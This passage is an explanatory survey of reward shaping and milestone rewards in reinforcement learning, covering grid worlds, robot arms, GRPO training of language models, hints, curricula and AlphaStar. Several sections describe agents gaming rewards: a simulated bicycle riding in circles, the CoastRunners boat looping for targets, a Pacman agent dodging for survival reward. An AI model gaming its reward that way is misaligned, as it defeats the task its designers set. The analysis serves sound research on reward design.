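The theorem shows which policy is best under the shaped reward, but it doesn't guarantee that an agent will find that policy. Suppose the agent in the building starts by estimating the value of every move at zero. The shaping reward at step 3 draws it towards the human route, and after some practice it correctly values that route at 0.349. Its estimate for the unused door is still zero because it has never gone through, and it never will if it always takes the move it rates highest. An agent with outcome reward alone could get stuck in the same way if it found the human route first, but shaping makes finding that route first more likely.

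A poorly chosen potential can also discourage an agent from trying the better route. If the start has a potential of 0.3 and the designer gave the room behind the door a potential of 0, thinking it was a dead end, the agent loses 0.3 as soon as it steps through the door. The human route loses the same amount in total, but not on the first step. An agent that explores only a little may try the door once or twice and give up before reaching the exit behind it.

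Many reinforcement learning algorithms keep a Q-value for each action in each state, which estimates how much reward will follow. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) proves that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates throughout training as an unshaped learner whose initial Q-values come from the potential. For many ways of choosing actions, the two learners' behaviour is also indistinguishable. The potential is in effect the agent's first guess at future reward, and experience can correct it only in the states the agent visits. Its role is similar to that of the human games AlphaGo first learned from.

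Klassen notes that if the potential Φ(s) equalled the true value of each state under the optimal policy, the agent would have almost nothing left to learn. But computing those values requires knowing the shortcut. A designer who knows only the human route will underrate the rooms along the shortcut, so the agent will start out underrating them too.

Telescoping also gives every trajectory from the same start the same total shaping reward, whether it fails at the first step or after passing both milestones. Potential-based shaping helps algorithms that evaluate individual steps, but an algorithm that scores whole attempts by their total reward, as some methods for training language models do, can't use it to tell an attempt that nearly succeeded from one that failed immediately.

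### Milestones that no route can skip

Potentials also usually take extra engineering to build, according to *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (Zhai, Baek and colleagues, 2021). The paper examines when plain bonuses are enough, and its answer depends on whether an agent can succeed without reaching the milestone.

They measure computation in rounds of value iteration, a procedure that estimates how much reward can follow from each state. Each round sets a state's estimate to the best available sum of the next reward and the discounted estimate for the state after it. All estimates start at zero. With outcome reward alone, only states next to the goal have a positive estimate after one round, only states within two steps after two rounds, and so on. In one small grid with walls, the start is 8 steps from the goal, so an agent that always moves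 towards the highest estimate can't find its way until round 8.

Zhai and colleagues then reward two unavoidable milestones. Positive estimates now spread backwards from both the milestones and the goal. The agent needs only enough information to reach the next milestone, and since the longest gap is 3 steps, 3 rounds are enough. The agent still takes the shortest path. Every route visits the same milestone states in the same order, so the bonuses give no reason to prefer one route over another, and taking the shortest path between consecutive milestones gives the shortest path overall.

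This depends on the model's strict definition of a milestone as a particular state, from which the agent faces the same remaining task however it got there. Designers more often reward events, such as opening a door, which can leave the agent in a better or worse position to reach the goal. Suppose every method must open the door, and one opens it at step 2 and reaches the goal at step 10, while another opens it at step 6 and reaches the goal at step 8. With a discount of 0.9 per step and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, outcome reward alone favours the second method by 0.430 to 0.349. A bonus above about 0.29 for opening the door reverses that, because the first method collects the bonus sooner. Rewarding an unavoidable event can therefore still distort the choice of strategy if the agent discounts future rewards.

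When milestones are optional, agents are no longer guaranteed to learn the shortest path, even under the strict model. Zhai and colleagues tested this in a grid with three routes to a goal, each behind a different series of locked doors. Picking up a key or opening a door earned 2 points. The shortest route took 12 steps and had the fewest doors. Using Q-learning with some random moves, they trained 100 agents with a final reward of 10 points and another 100 with a final reward of 1,000. The table gives the average number of steps the agents took when tested.

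| Training episodes | Final reward 10 | Final reward 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 24.7 | 22.5 |
| 750 | 22.9 | 19.4 |
| 1,550 | 23.4 | 13.0 |
| 3,150 | 24.0 | 12.2 |

With the smaller final reward of 10, all 100 agents ended on a 24-step route that earned 12 points in bonuses. They reached the goal every time, so measuring their success rate would not have revealed a problem. The discount of 0.9 explains why agents learned a different route with the larger reward of 1,000. That reward is worth 282 at 12 steps but only 80 at 24, a difference far greater than all the bonuses combined. With a final reward of 10, the difference is about 2 points.

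The agents with the larger reward also took long routes with many milestones at first, but abandoned them as training continued. This is a counterexample to the claim that further training does not undo the shift caused by milestones. Training undid the shift here because the final reward was large enough to keep the shortcut optimal and the agents kept trying other moves. However, the shortcut is easy to find by chance in a grid this small, so the result may not carry over to tasks where an unfamiliar route needs a long series of unlikely actions.

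Zhai and colleagues also trained a Q-learning agent on a small version of Pacman, in which a ghost chases the player. The player must eat every pellet to win, so the pellets are unavoidable milestones. The agent received a reward of 10 for winning and −10 for being caught. The win rates below are averages over 1,000 trials.

| Extra reward | 500 episodes | 1,000 episodes | 1,500 episodes | 2,500 episodes |
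|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.6% | 89.5% | 96.0% |
| 1 per pellet | 33.0% | 78.0% | 92.6% | 98.4% |
| 10 per pellet | 57.8% | 93.6% | 95.7% | 97.9% |
| 1 per pellet and 1 per step survived | 1.9% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 12.9% |

Pellet rewards made a large difference early in training and very little later. After 2,500 episodes, the agent with no extra reward had nearly caught up with the others. If pellet rewards capped performance, this agent should eventually overtake the others, but it hadn't done so by then. Its win rate was still rising, so the experiment doesn't show which agent would be ahead after much longer training.

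### Gaming a milestone

The survival reward in the last row did a different kind of harm. An agent can collect it on every step, and Zhai and colleagues saw their agent concentrate on dodging the ghost instead of eating, until the ghost caught it. A designer might well mark survival as progress, since winning requires it, but rewarding it repeatedly causes the problem.

They give an even simpler case, in which the agent can stay at a milestone worth 100 or go to a goal worth 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, collecting 100 on every step forever is worth 1,000, so the agent never leaves. Any repeatable bonus above 1, a tenth of the final reward, would keep it there. They avoid this problem in their theory by assuming that an agent can reach each milestone only once per attempt, so it gains nothing by staying after it collects the bonus.

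In the best-known early case, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a distant goal while keeping it upright (*Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, 1998). In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, and earned reward on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal.

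Klassen reduces this to a line of four positions with a reward of 100 at the end. Each step subtracts 1, and a step toward the goal adds a bonus of 3. A step forward therefore gains 2 and a step back loses 1, so an agent can go back and forth forever, gaining 1 on each round trip. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 at each position, a step back loses 4. The round trip then loses 2, the same as without shaping, so the agent has a reason to continue to the goal.

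The same problem appeared in the commercial boat-racing game CoastRunners. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none directly for progress around it. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming that it would reflect how well the agent raced. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Without finishing the race, it scored on average 20% more than human players, even though it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way.

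DeepMind (2020) presents the boat as an example of shaping that changed the optimal policy because it was not potential-based. The targets did make looping the optimal policy, but according to OpenAI, the agent received no separate reward for finishing the race. The example therefore shows what happens when milestones replace the outcome reward, but not how large the targets' rewards could have been before the agent stopped trying to win, had winning also been rewarded.

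The bicycle and boat agents, which people often cite as warnings against human-designed milestones, gamed their milestones by earning the extra reward without accomplishing the task. Neither was limited to human strategies. The bicycle agent rode in circles, which few cyclists would do to reach a destination, and the boat agent scored in a way its designers had not thought of. An agent confined by its milestones does accomplish the task, but only by routes that pass through them, as the agents on the 24-step path did. Measuring the outcome reveals gaming but can miss confinement, because a confined agent can still have a perfect success rate.

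Gaming and confinement also have different remedies. One fix for gaming is to give bonuses only when the attempt succeeds. In the building, the agent then receives 1 + 2b at step 10 if it takes the human route and succeeds, and nothing if it visits the milestones and stops. But the human route still becomes optimal once b exceeds about 0.35, so this fix only raises the bonus size at which confinement begins. It also removes feedback that an agent needs early in training.

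| How the designer pays | Can the agent profit without succeeding? | Can the bonuses make a worse route optimal? | Does an agent that always fails learn anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On every visit to a milestone | Yes, without limit | Yes | Yes |
| Once per attempt | Yes, up to the sum of the bonuses | Yes, if they are large enough | Yes |
| Once, and only after success | No | Yes, if they are large enough | No |
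| By differences in potential | No | No | Yes, if it learns from individual steps |

OpenAI's suggestions include training the agent on human demonstrations, since most people would try to finish the course. That would probably have stopped the boat from circling, but it would also have pulled the agent towards the way people race. A designer who tries to prevent reward gaming may therefore limit the agent to human strategies.

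### Do shaped rewards hold back robot arms?

In robotics, the extra reward often depends on distance to the goal, so the agent gets feedback on every step instead of only at a few marked points. Several experiments compare this reward with one given only for success. They are closer to practical training than the grid experiments are, but their results conflict.

Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, trained a simulated robot arm to push a box to a target, slide a puck to a target beyond its reach, and pick up a box and hold it in the air. Their method learns more from failures, without any milestones. If the arm pushes the box to the wrong place, the learning algorithm stores the attempt twice, as a failure to reach the intended target and as a success at reaching the place where the box ended up. In a toy problem where an agent had to turn one string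 of bits into another by flipping one bit at a time, ordinary learning worked for strings of up to 13 bits, and learning with hindsight worked for strings of up to 50.

Andrychowicz and colleagues then tried the robot tasks with rewards based on the distance between the object and its target. Neither the standard learning algorithm, DDPG, nor DDPG with hindsight solved any task with these shaped rewards, though DDPG with hindsight had learned from success or failure alone. They suggest that the shaped rewards failed because they differed from the condition for success, and because they penalised the agent for moving the box the wrong way, which could discourage exploration. Some agents learned not to touch the box at all. The penalty for early mistakes stopped them from practising, so this was not a case of gaming the reward or being confined to a human method.

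Their arm did have another kind of human help. In the picking task, half of the training attempts began with the box already in the gripper, because at first they couldn't train a successful policy without this. They later found that it was enough to put the target on the table in some attempts and in the air in others. Both tricks change the practice tasks but not the reward, so neither reduces the reward for a strategy that doesn't need a particular grasp or order of movements.

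A follow-up by some of the same researchers found a weaker effect. In *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues used similar arm tasks and added a robotic hand that had to turn a block, an egg or a pen. They ran each combination of algorithm and reward with five random seeds. This time DDPG with hindsight did learn from distance rewards, although it did better without them. Plain DDPG usually learned more easily with distance rewards. *How Much Do Unstated Problem Constraints Limit Deep Robotic Reinforcement Learning?* (2019) reports that, even with hindsight, distance rewards worked better than rewards for success alone on its arm-reaching tasks. Whether shaping helps evidently depends on the learning algorithm and the details of the task, so results from one robot arm don't support a general conclusion.

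Plappert and colleagues suggest that distance rewards hurt performance partly because they favour a particular strategy. To rotate an object in the hand, it may be best to get a good grip first and then turn it. A distance reward gives no credit for the grip and encourages the agent to turn the object directly towards the goal. This would confine the agent to a strategy, though one that a person might avoid. They also offer an explanation unrelated to strategy, which is that predicting future reward is easier when the network only needs to separate success from failure. They didn't test the explanations separately, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed to the gap.

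The clearest evidence that dense guidance can lead to a worse final policy comes from Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*. A simulated arm with two joints had to bring its fingertip to a target, which was smaller in the harder version of the task. They compared three rewards:

- a guiding reward, which penalised distance from the target on each step and paid 1 for each step inside it
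- a contact reward, which paid 1 for each step inside the target and nothing elsewhere
- a minimum-time reward, which charged 1 per step until the fingertip came almost to rest at the target

They trained 30 agents with each reward, using the same algorithm and settings, and measured how quickly the finished agents reached the target. Agents learned fastest with the guiding reward. With the minimum-time reward, they learned more slowly and erratically, but the finished agents reached the target about three times as fast in the easy version and twice as fast in the hard one, and stayed inside it longer.

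In the hard version, the minimum-time agents even scored better on the guiding reward than the agents trained with it. So the guiding reward can't simply have made a slower policy optimal, because the agents trained with it had missed a policy that scored higher. A reward can impede learning even when its optimum is acceptable. The result looks like the pattern Sutton describes, in which learning starts quickly and plateaus early.

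The comparison is confounded, however, because the attempts also ended differently. With the guiding and contact rewards, every attempt lasted 1,000 steps, and an agent that reached the target was supposed to stay there. With the minimum-time reward, the attempt ended on arrival and a new one began. For the same amount of training, a competent minimum-time agent probably got far more practice at reaching, which may account for part of its speed. Vasan and colleagues didn't add a guiding reward to an otherwise identical minimum-time task, which would have isolated the guiding reward's effect. They also didn't sort the movements by strategy, so we can't say whether the guided agents were all slow in the same way.

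Hand-tuned rewards can also overfit to one learning algorithm. Booth, Knox and colleagues point out in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) that experts usually design dense rewards by trial and error. According to Vasan and colleagues' summary of the findings, this process can tailor a reward to the algorithm used in the trials, so that it works less well with others. A designer who keeps adjusting milestone bonuses until training looks good may run the same risk.

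The minimum-time agents could learn only because their untrained movements sometimes reached the target by accident. Vasan and colleagues found that the number of these accidental hits predicted how well the agents would learn. They judged an average of 10 hits in 20,000 steps to be sufficient, and reached that rate partly by choosing how long an attempt could run before the arm restarted from another position. This changes how the agent explores but not the task, since time continues to count across restarts. With this tuning, four different physical robots learned from camera images and a constant penalty per step within two to three hours.

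## Why can learning from the final outcome alone fail to start?

A robot arm that moves at random will sometimes hit its target. Success by chance is much rarer when a task takes many steps that must all go right.

Suppose fixing the tax bug takes 20 steps. The agent gets each step right with probability 0.7, and any mistake ruins the attempt. Its chance of success is then

0.7²⁰ ≈ 0.0008

which is 0.08%, or about one attempt in 1,250. Many learning algorithms make a group of attempts at the same task and compare them. In a group of 16, the chance of at least one success is

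1 − (1 − 0.0008)¹⁶ ≈ 0.013

so only about one group in 80 contains a success. Now let the designer mark the fifth step as a milestone. An attempt reaches it with probability 0.7⁵, or 17%, and the chance that at least one of the 16 does so is

1 − (1 − 0.168)¹⁶ ≈ 0.95

The agent now gets useful feedback from nearly every group. Once it has mastered the first five steps, a second milestone five steps later is as easy to reach as the first. Milestones at steps 5, 10 and 15 therefore split a task with a 1 in 1,250 chance of success into four stages, each with a chance of about 1 in 6.

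The chance of success depends heavily on the agent's initial skill. If the agent has a 0.8 chance of getting each step right, 17% of groups contain a success. At 0.9, 87% do, so the agent hardly needs milestones. At 0.5, a single attempt has about a one-in-a-million chance of success, and only 40% of groups reach even the first milestone. Real agents can notice and fix some of their mistakes, so their chances are better than calculated here.

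### What GRPO learns from a group of failures

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a common algorithm for training language models by reinforcement learning. It gives each attempt i in a group an advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε)

where rᵢ is the attempt's reward, r̄ is the group's average, σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. When one attempt in 16 succeeds, the success has an advantage of about 3.9 and each failure about −0.26. When all 16 fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing to the update. The same happens when all 16 succeed.

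The failures may still differ in informative ways. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes eight failed attempts at one problem by a model that could run code. Four ran out of space without running any code, one was cut off after a single failed call, and three ran code repeatedly but based their solutions on the same kind of mistake. All eight scored zero, so GRPO treated them as equally good.

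Making more attempts helps only slowly. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the probability that a group of G attempts contains both successes and failures as 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ, which is close to Gp when the success rate p is small. The bug-fixing agent would need groups of about 870 attempts for half of them to contain both.

A milestone reward breaks the tie. If three of the 16 failed attempts reach a milestone worth 0.2, their advantages are about 2.1 and the others' are about −0.5. A bonus of 0.01 would produce the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the bonus. Tiny bonuses might therefore seem to give all the early feedback without making a shortcut much less attractive.

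But the same cancellation can later penalize the shortcut. Suppose the agent now succeeds every time, half the time through the milestone and half the time by the shortcut. The bonus is the only difference in reward between the attempts, so GRPO gives the milestone attempts an advantage of +1 and the shortcut attempts −1, however small the bonus is. A variant called Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantage stays proportional to the bonus. Potential-based shaping favors neither route under either version, since it adds the same total to every attempt.

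### Is the chance of success really zero?

A language model usually trains on many tasks at once, and what it learns from one may help it with another, so a task it fails on every attempt at first can become solvable later. The model may also have been able to solve the task from the start, since an agent that succeeds on 4.5% of attempts still has about a 1 in 20 chance of failing 64 in a row.

*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) collected maths problems that the language model Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. On fresh attempts the model succeeded 0.57% of the time, and reinforcement learning with outcome reward alone raised this to 13.55%. So learning from outcome reward alone can start from a very low success rate.

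Learning from the final outcome alone can start but still leave most problems unsolved. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) followed 147 problems that a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, had failed 64 times each. GRPO training raised pass@8, the share of problems for which at least one of eight sampled attempts succeeds, from near zero to about 24% within 400 updates. But after 1,200 updates, the model still had no successes on more than three quarters of the problems.

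Qu and colleagues found that encouraging the model to try more varied things was not enough. Giving it a bonus for randomness in its word choice and making larger updates after rare successes both made its output increasingly random, but neither helped it solve many more problems. Rewarding the model when at least one of several attempts succeeded worked less well than ordinary training.

### Why step-by-step rewards stayed at zero on star graphs

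In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied a task that a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never solved at first. The model received a list of the connections in a star graph, which has several branches leading out of a central point, and had to give the path from the centre to the tip of one branch. The hard version had ten branches of length ten.

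They tested four training methods:

- Dr. GRPO, with outcome reward alone
- VinePPO, which scores each step of the model's reasoning
- Rewarding Progress, which adds step scores based on a second policy, the prover, to the outcome reward
- Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning, which trains the model to succeed at least once in several attempts

All four methods stayed at zero on the hard graphs, even though Prakash and Buvanesh trained the two step-scoring methods for about five times as long as the other two. All four learned the task on graphs with three branches of length three, where the untrained model succeeded about 20% of the time.

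The step scores failed because of how the two methods calculate them. The score for step i is

V(after step i) − V(before step i)

where V estimates the chance of success from that point. To estimate it, Prakash and Buvanesh had a model finish the solution three times from the same point and averaged the results. If none of these continuations succeeds, both values are zero and so is the score. Nobody had chosen any intermediate event to count as progress. The experiment therefore doesn't show that hand-set milestones fail, because a milestone pays even when every continuation from it ends in failure.

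In a follow-up test that is more worrying for milestones, Prakash and Buvanesh replaced the prover with stronger models that could already solve about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. About half or more of the step scores were non-zero, yet the model being trained still never succeeded, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters. Prakash and Buvanesh think the provers were too different from the model being trained. A milestone chosen by a person could have the same fault if it marks a position from which an expert would easily finish but the model can't.

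Adding easier graphs to the training set let the model learn the task with no change to the algorithm or the reward. When half the examples had five branches of length five, the model learned the ten-by-ten graphs too. With two other kinds of easy graph, it mastered the easy half but kept failing the hard half. When the easy graphs had two branches of length five, the model often explored two branches and then gave an answer. When they had five branches of length two, it could look up the answer directly and didn't learn to backtrack. Mixing all the sizes together worked, so a designer with several kinds of easy task may not need to know which one works.

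In this task, a milestone might also have ruled out working backwards. Searching outward from the centre means choosing among ten branches, but working back from the named tip involves no choices, because each point along a branch has only one way onward. Prakash and Buvanesh describe following a branch to its end, returning and trying the other branches as useful skills. If a designer rewarded those steps, an agent that worked backwards would receive less reward than one that searched outward. The five-by-five graphs leave both methods open because the reward still depends only on the final path.

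### Paying for milestones on one maths problem

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested hand-set milestones on only one problem. They also ran a simpler experiment with partial credit, in which a model had to produce a particular film quotation. One version rewarded only text that contained the exact quotation. The other gave a reward of 1 − D/n, where D is the number of single-character edits needed to turn the model's text into the quotation and n is the length of the longer of the two.

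Before this reinforcement learning, Qwen3-1.7B produced the quotation in 0.48% of samples. Training with the exact-match reward raised this to 10.0%, and training with the edit-distance reward raised it to 48.8%. But the larger Qwen3-8B, which never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples before training, stayed at zero with either reward. Graded feedback doesn't help if no attempt comes close enough to earn a noticeably better grade than the rest, which may be what happened with Qwen3-8B.

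The milestone experiment used a problem from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. It asks how many pairs of integers x and y between −100 and 100 satisfy

12x² − xy − 6y² = 0

The left side factors into (4x − 3y)(3x + 2y). The first factor is zero for 51 pairs and the second for 67, but both counts include (0, 0), so the answer is 117. Clay and colleagues had a second language model check each attempt for five milestones and awarded credit as follows.

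| Milestone | Credit |
|---|---|
| Setting up a valid algebraic approach | 0.05 |
| Finding the relationships between x and y | 0.05 |
| Applying the limits of −100 and 100 correctly | 0.10 |
| Counting the solutions in at least one case | 0.15 |
| Subtracting the pair that was counted twice | 0.25 |

Later milestones gave larger rewards to encourage the model to keep going. An answer of 118, which misses only the last correction, received a reward of 0.6, and the right answer received 1. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the right answer in 3.9% of samples. Outcome reward alone raised this to 10.2%, whereas the milestone reward raised it to 92.2%. When Clay and colleagues first trained the model to imitate a correct solution, it gave the right answer in 26.6% of samples, and outcome reward alone then raised this to 85.9%.

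Clay and colleagues also trained a version of the model not to give the right answer. Under the milestone reward, this version's average reward then rose to about 0.6, but it never answered correctly. Since 0.6 is both the sum of the five credits and the reward for 118, the model had apparently learned to earn nearly all the reward it could get without a correct answer. Clay and colleagues see this as partial learning. But the model can also get stuck at this point, because a group of attempts that all earn 0.6 gives GRPO no more guidance than a group that all earn zero.

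The large gain on the unaltered model shows that milestones can help a lot when outcome reward is barely working. It doesn't show that the model learned to solve similar problems, since it trained on one problem with one answer. Outcome reward might also still have worked at 3.9%. In the quotation task, a model that started at 3.5% plateaued for about 40 updates and then reached 99.9% with the exact-match reward.

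Their reward also handles milestones in an unusual way that reduces the risk of confinement. A correct answer earns exactly 1 whether or not the attempt reached any milestones, so only failed attempts receive milestone credit. In the bug-fixing example, the careful method succeeds 60% of the time and collects 0.5 in milestone rewards. If it received those rewards only when it failed, it would earn

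0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8

on average, the same as the rollback and less than the 1.1 it earned under the original scheme. Larger bonuses would still favour the careful method. But as an agent's failures become rarer, so do the payments, and the milestones largely withdraw themselves. Clay and colleagues report that the trained model's solutions combined steps in ways that differed from the reference solution, although they don't say how often.

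### Other ways to get a first success

Training on easier star graphs worked because the same procedure solves small and large graphs. Maths problems are more varied, and Qu and colleagues found that adding easy ones made a model worse at hard ones. After training on hard problems alone, the model succeeded in 13.55% of its attempts at them. Adding an equal number of easy problems lowered this to 8.22%, and adding about four times as many lowered it to 2.24%. They suggest that training concentrates on tasks that already produce reward, at the expense of the others. In a test with one easy and one hard problem, the easy problem slowed learning on the hard one much more when the two were unrelated. A designer who relies on easy tasks therefore needs some idea of which skills carry over to the hard ones.

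In *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (2026), the language model, rather than a person, writes the easier problems, such as a special case or a version with fewer conditions. People still write the prompt's advice to try a simpler related problem first.

A designer with a complete solution can start the agent partway through it. *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2024) starts the agent near the end of a demonstration and moves the starting point back in five or six stages. If the 20-step agent starts at step 15, with five steps left, it succeeds 17% of the time. It reached the first milestone at the same rate, but here the reward is for finishing the task. In the last stage the agent starts from the beginning with ordinary outcome reward, so the reward doesn't penalise a different route. But its early practice was all near one known solution,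 so it may keep using the second half of that solution.

Hints work in a similar way with language models. Qu and colleagues gave the model the opening of a human solution, usually the shortest opening that had led to at least one success, and told it to continue from there. Half the training examples included these hints. When tested without hints, the model solved 42.5% of the hard problems in at least one of 16 attempts, compared with 32.9% after training with outcome reward alone. The difference for single attempts was smaller, at 15.5% against 13.6%.

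The model also learned human ideas from the hints. In an example that Qu and colleagues analysed, the trained model used concepts from the human solution even when it no longer had the hint. When they told the model during training not to repeat or refer to the hint, its later solution without the hint took a different path, but the model also solved fewer problems without hints. The human ideas therefore seem to have been part of what helped it.

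Hints can also come from the model itself. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) took problems that a model had failed 512 times and kept sampling until it produced one correct solution to each. They used excerpts from these solutions as hints and trained on problems with and without them. Including the sampling, this took half as much computation to reach the same training reward as the best alternative, which was to imitate the correct solutions and then apply reinforcement learning. At 0.08% per attempt, the bug-fixing agent would need about 1,250 attempts on average to find its first solution, which is a lot of computation but possible, whereas a success rate of one in a million would make this impractical for most tasks.

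In one problem that Setlur and colleagues studied, more than half of the hints mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and the model initially used it in almost 90% of its hinted answers. During training it used that theorem less and less and turned to Dirichlet's theorem, which had appeared in fewer than 2% of its answers at the start. The change carried over to answers without hints. They tracked these strategies by keyword search on only two problems, but the result shows that an agent can abandon the strategy that got it started.

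They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the best policy for hinted and unhinted problems together is also the best for the unhinted problems alone. One assumption is that the hints come from correct solutions that the model could in principle learn to produce reliably. Bonuses for optional milestones have no such guarantee. They also show that, for some tasks, ordinary reinforcement learning needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with solution length, while training with hints needs far fewer.

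A trainer can withdraw hints gradually. In *Max Out GRPO Signal*, Beliaev (2026) adjusted the length of hints during training to keep the success rate near 50%, where rewards within a group of attempts vary most, then shortened them to nothing over roughly the last fifth of training. With equal training computation, the smallest of his models solved 2.1 times as many new problems without hints as one trained by ordinary GRPO. Its accuracy without hints showed no lasting drop as the hints disappeared. *MENTOR* (2026) adds hints only to problems on which every attempt has failed.

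Demonstrations have a more mixed record. When Qu and colleagues trained the model to imitate complete human solutions, only 2.0% of its attempts at the hard problems succeeded, and further reinforcement learning produced almost no gains over ordinary training. They attribute this to the difference between how people write solutions and how the model reasons. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) used demonstrations closer to the smaller model's own work, with a larger model correcting individual steps. On problems the smaller model had been unable to solve even with these corrections, imitation raised its success rate from zero to 17.3% in maths and 20.4% in search tasks. Reinforcement learning then raised these rates to 24.3% and 26.3%.

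An agent may even be able to learn from its failures without seeing a success. Light, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, had a coding model explain what went wrong in its attempts and then trained it to reproduce the explanations. On two tasks it had failed 64 times out of 64, its success rate reached 1.75% and 3.29% after 40 updates. These gains are hard to interpret, because a model that already succeeded 1.75% of the time would fail 64 times in a row almost a third of the time. The evidence is somewhat better on a third task, where the model went from two successes in 64 attempts to a success rate of about 12%.

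| Remedy | Human knowledge it uses | How it could favour human strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone rewards | Which events count as progress | Routes that skip an optional milestone can earn less |
| Easier tasks | Which tasks call for the same skills | The agent may learn a method that suits the easy tasks best |
| Demonstrations | Complete solutions | Imitation makes other routes improbable |
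| Later starting points | The states along a known solution | Early practice stays close to that solution |
| Hints | The beginning of a solution | Ideas from the hints can remain after the hints are gone |
| Explanations of failures | Instructions on what to look for, and feedback such as test results | The explanations may repeat familiar ideas from human text |

### Are milestones necessary?

An agent that always fails needs feedback besides the final outcome, but it doesn't have to come from milestones. Easier tasks were enough for the star graphs, and hints helped with hard maths problems. The only direct comparison here between hand-set milestones and another remedy is on the AIME problem, where milestones led to 92.2% correct answers and a demonstration followed by outcome reward led to 85.9%. This small gap on a single problem doesn't settle which remedy works best in general. The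 alternatives have an advantage if the aim is to keep unfamiliar strategies open, because most of them don't change the reward, so an agent that finds a shortcut still earns full reward.

A designer training the bug-fixing agent would have several of these options. Most software projects have simple bugs as well as difficult ones, and a record of past repairs. The training program can also restore the code to any earlier state. Milestones are harder to replace when nobody has a complete solution, no easier version teaches the right skills, and the agent can't restart from the middle. Even then, a designer may recognise progress without knowing how to finish the task.

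## Have game and racing agents given human milestones gone beyond human strategies?

Some have. OpenAI gave a team of agents twenty rewards and penalties besides winning in the computer game Dota 2, and the team beat the world champions while playing in a recognisably different style. Researchers in Zurich rewarded a racing drone for progress towards each gate, and it beat three champion pilots while flying a different path from theirs. But nobody trained an equally strong agent without the milestones in either case, so we don't know which strategies the milestones ruled out.

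Milestones also differ in how much they prescribe. A reward for passing a gate lets the agent choose its route, while a reward for copying a human opening specifies the moves. DeepMind used the more prescriptive kind for AlphaStar, its agent for the computer game StarCraft II.

### How AlphaStar learned from human openings

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, put up buildings and produce armies in real time, and a player who loses every building loses the game. A game takes about ten minutes and thousands of actions, each chosen from about 10²⁶ possibilities. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* why it is hard to discover new strategies by playing to win. An agent that has learned to fight well with ground units will use flying units badly at first and lose more often, so training discourages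 it from trying them. Random exploration is also very unlikely to produce the long, precise series of actions needed to build flying units and use them well.

DeepMind therefore began by training a network to imitate people by predicting their actions in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. Vinyals and colleagues also extracted a summary, called z, from each recording. It contains the player's build order (the first 20 buildings and units) and a record of which units, buildings and upgrades appeared during the game. The network usually received z as an input, so it learned to play the way z described.

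Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. DeepMind added two kinds of human guidance:

- **An imitation penalty.** Throughout training, the agent paid a cost when its action probabilities differed from those of the imitation network.
- **A strategy reward.** In some games, the agent received a z drawn at random from human games and earned extra reward for following it.

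The strategy reward compares build orders by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one list into the other. If z begins with A, B, C, D and the agent builds A, C, D, E, the distance is 2, because B must be removed and E added. A second measure counts how many units, buildings and upgrades differ between z and the agent's game. Each type of reward was active only 25% of the time, and in some games the agent had no z and could choose its own strategy.

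StarCraft's rules don't require players to follow any of these build orders, so they are optional milestones. But this reward is less confining than a fixed bonus would be, because the rewarded opening changes from game to game and no single opening gets a lasting advantage. The network also receives z as input, so it can learn to follow an opening when it is given one and to play differently when it isn't. In its rated games against people, AlphaStar played without a z.

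### How much did the strategy reward help?

Vinyals and colleagues measured the value of human data by adding one use of it at a time.

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with the imitation penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the strategy statistics in z | 1,540 |

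These tests used one map, only one of the game's three races, and none of the full system's specialised opponents. Training stopped after 10¹⁰ steps, perhaps a tenth or less of the experience in the full run. On this rating scale, a program that never acts has 0, the easiest opponent built into the game has 418, and the built-in opponent called Elite has 603.

Without human data, the agent was weaker than the easiest built-in opponent. It trained against itself and its earlier versions, so it had opponents of its own strength, as AlphaGo Zero did. Evidently, well-matched opponents are not always enough for an agent to start learning from wins and losses, at least in a training run of this length.

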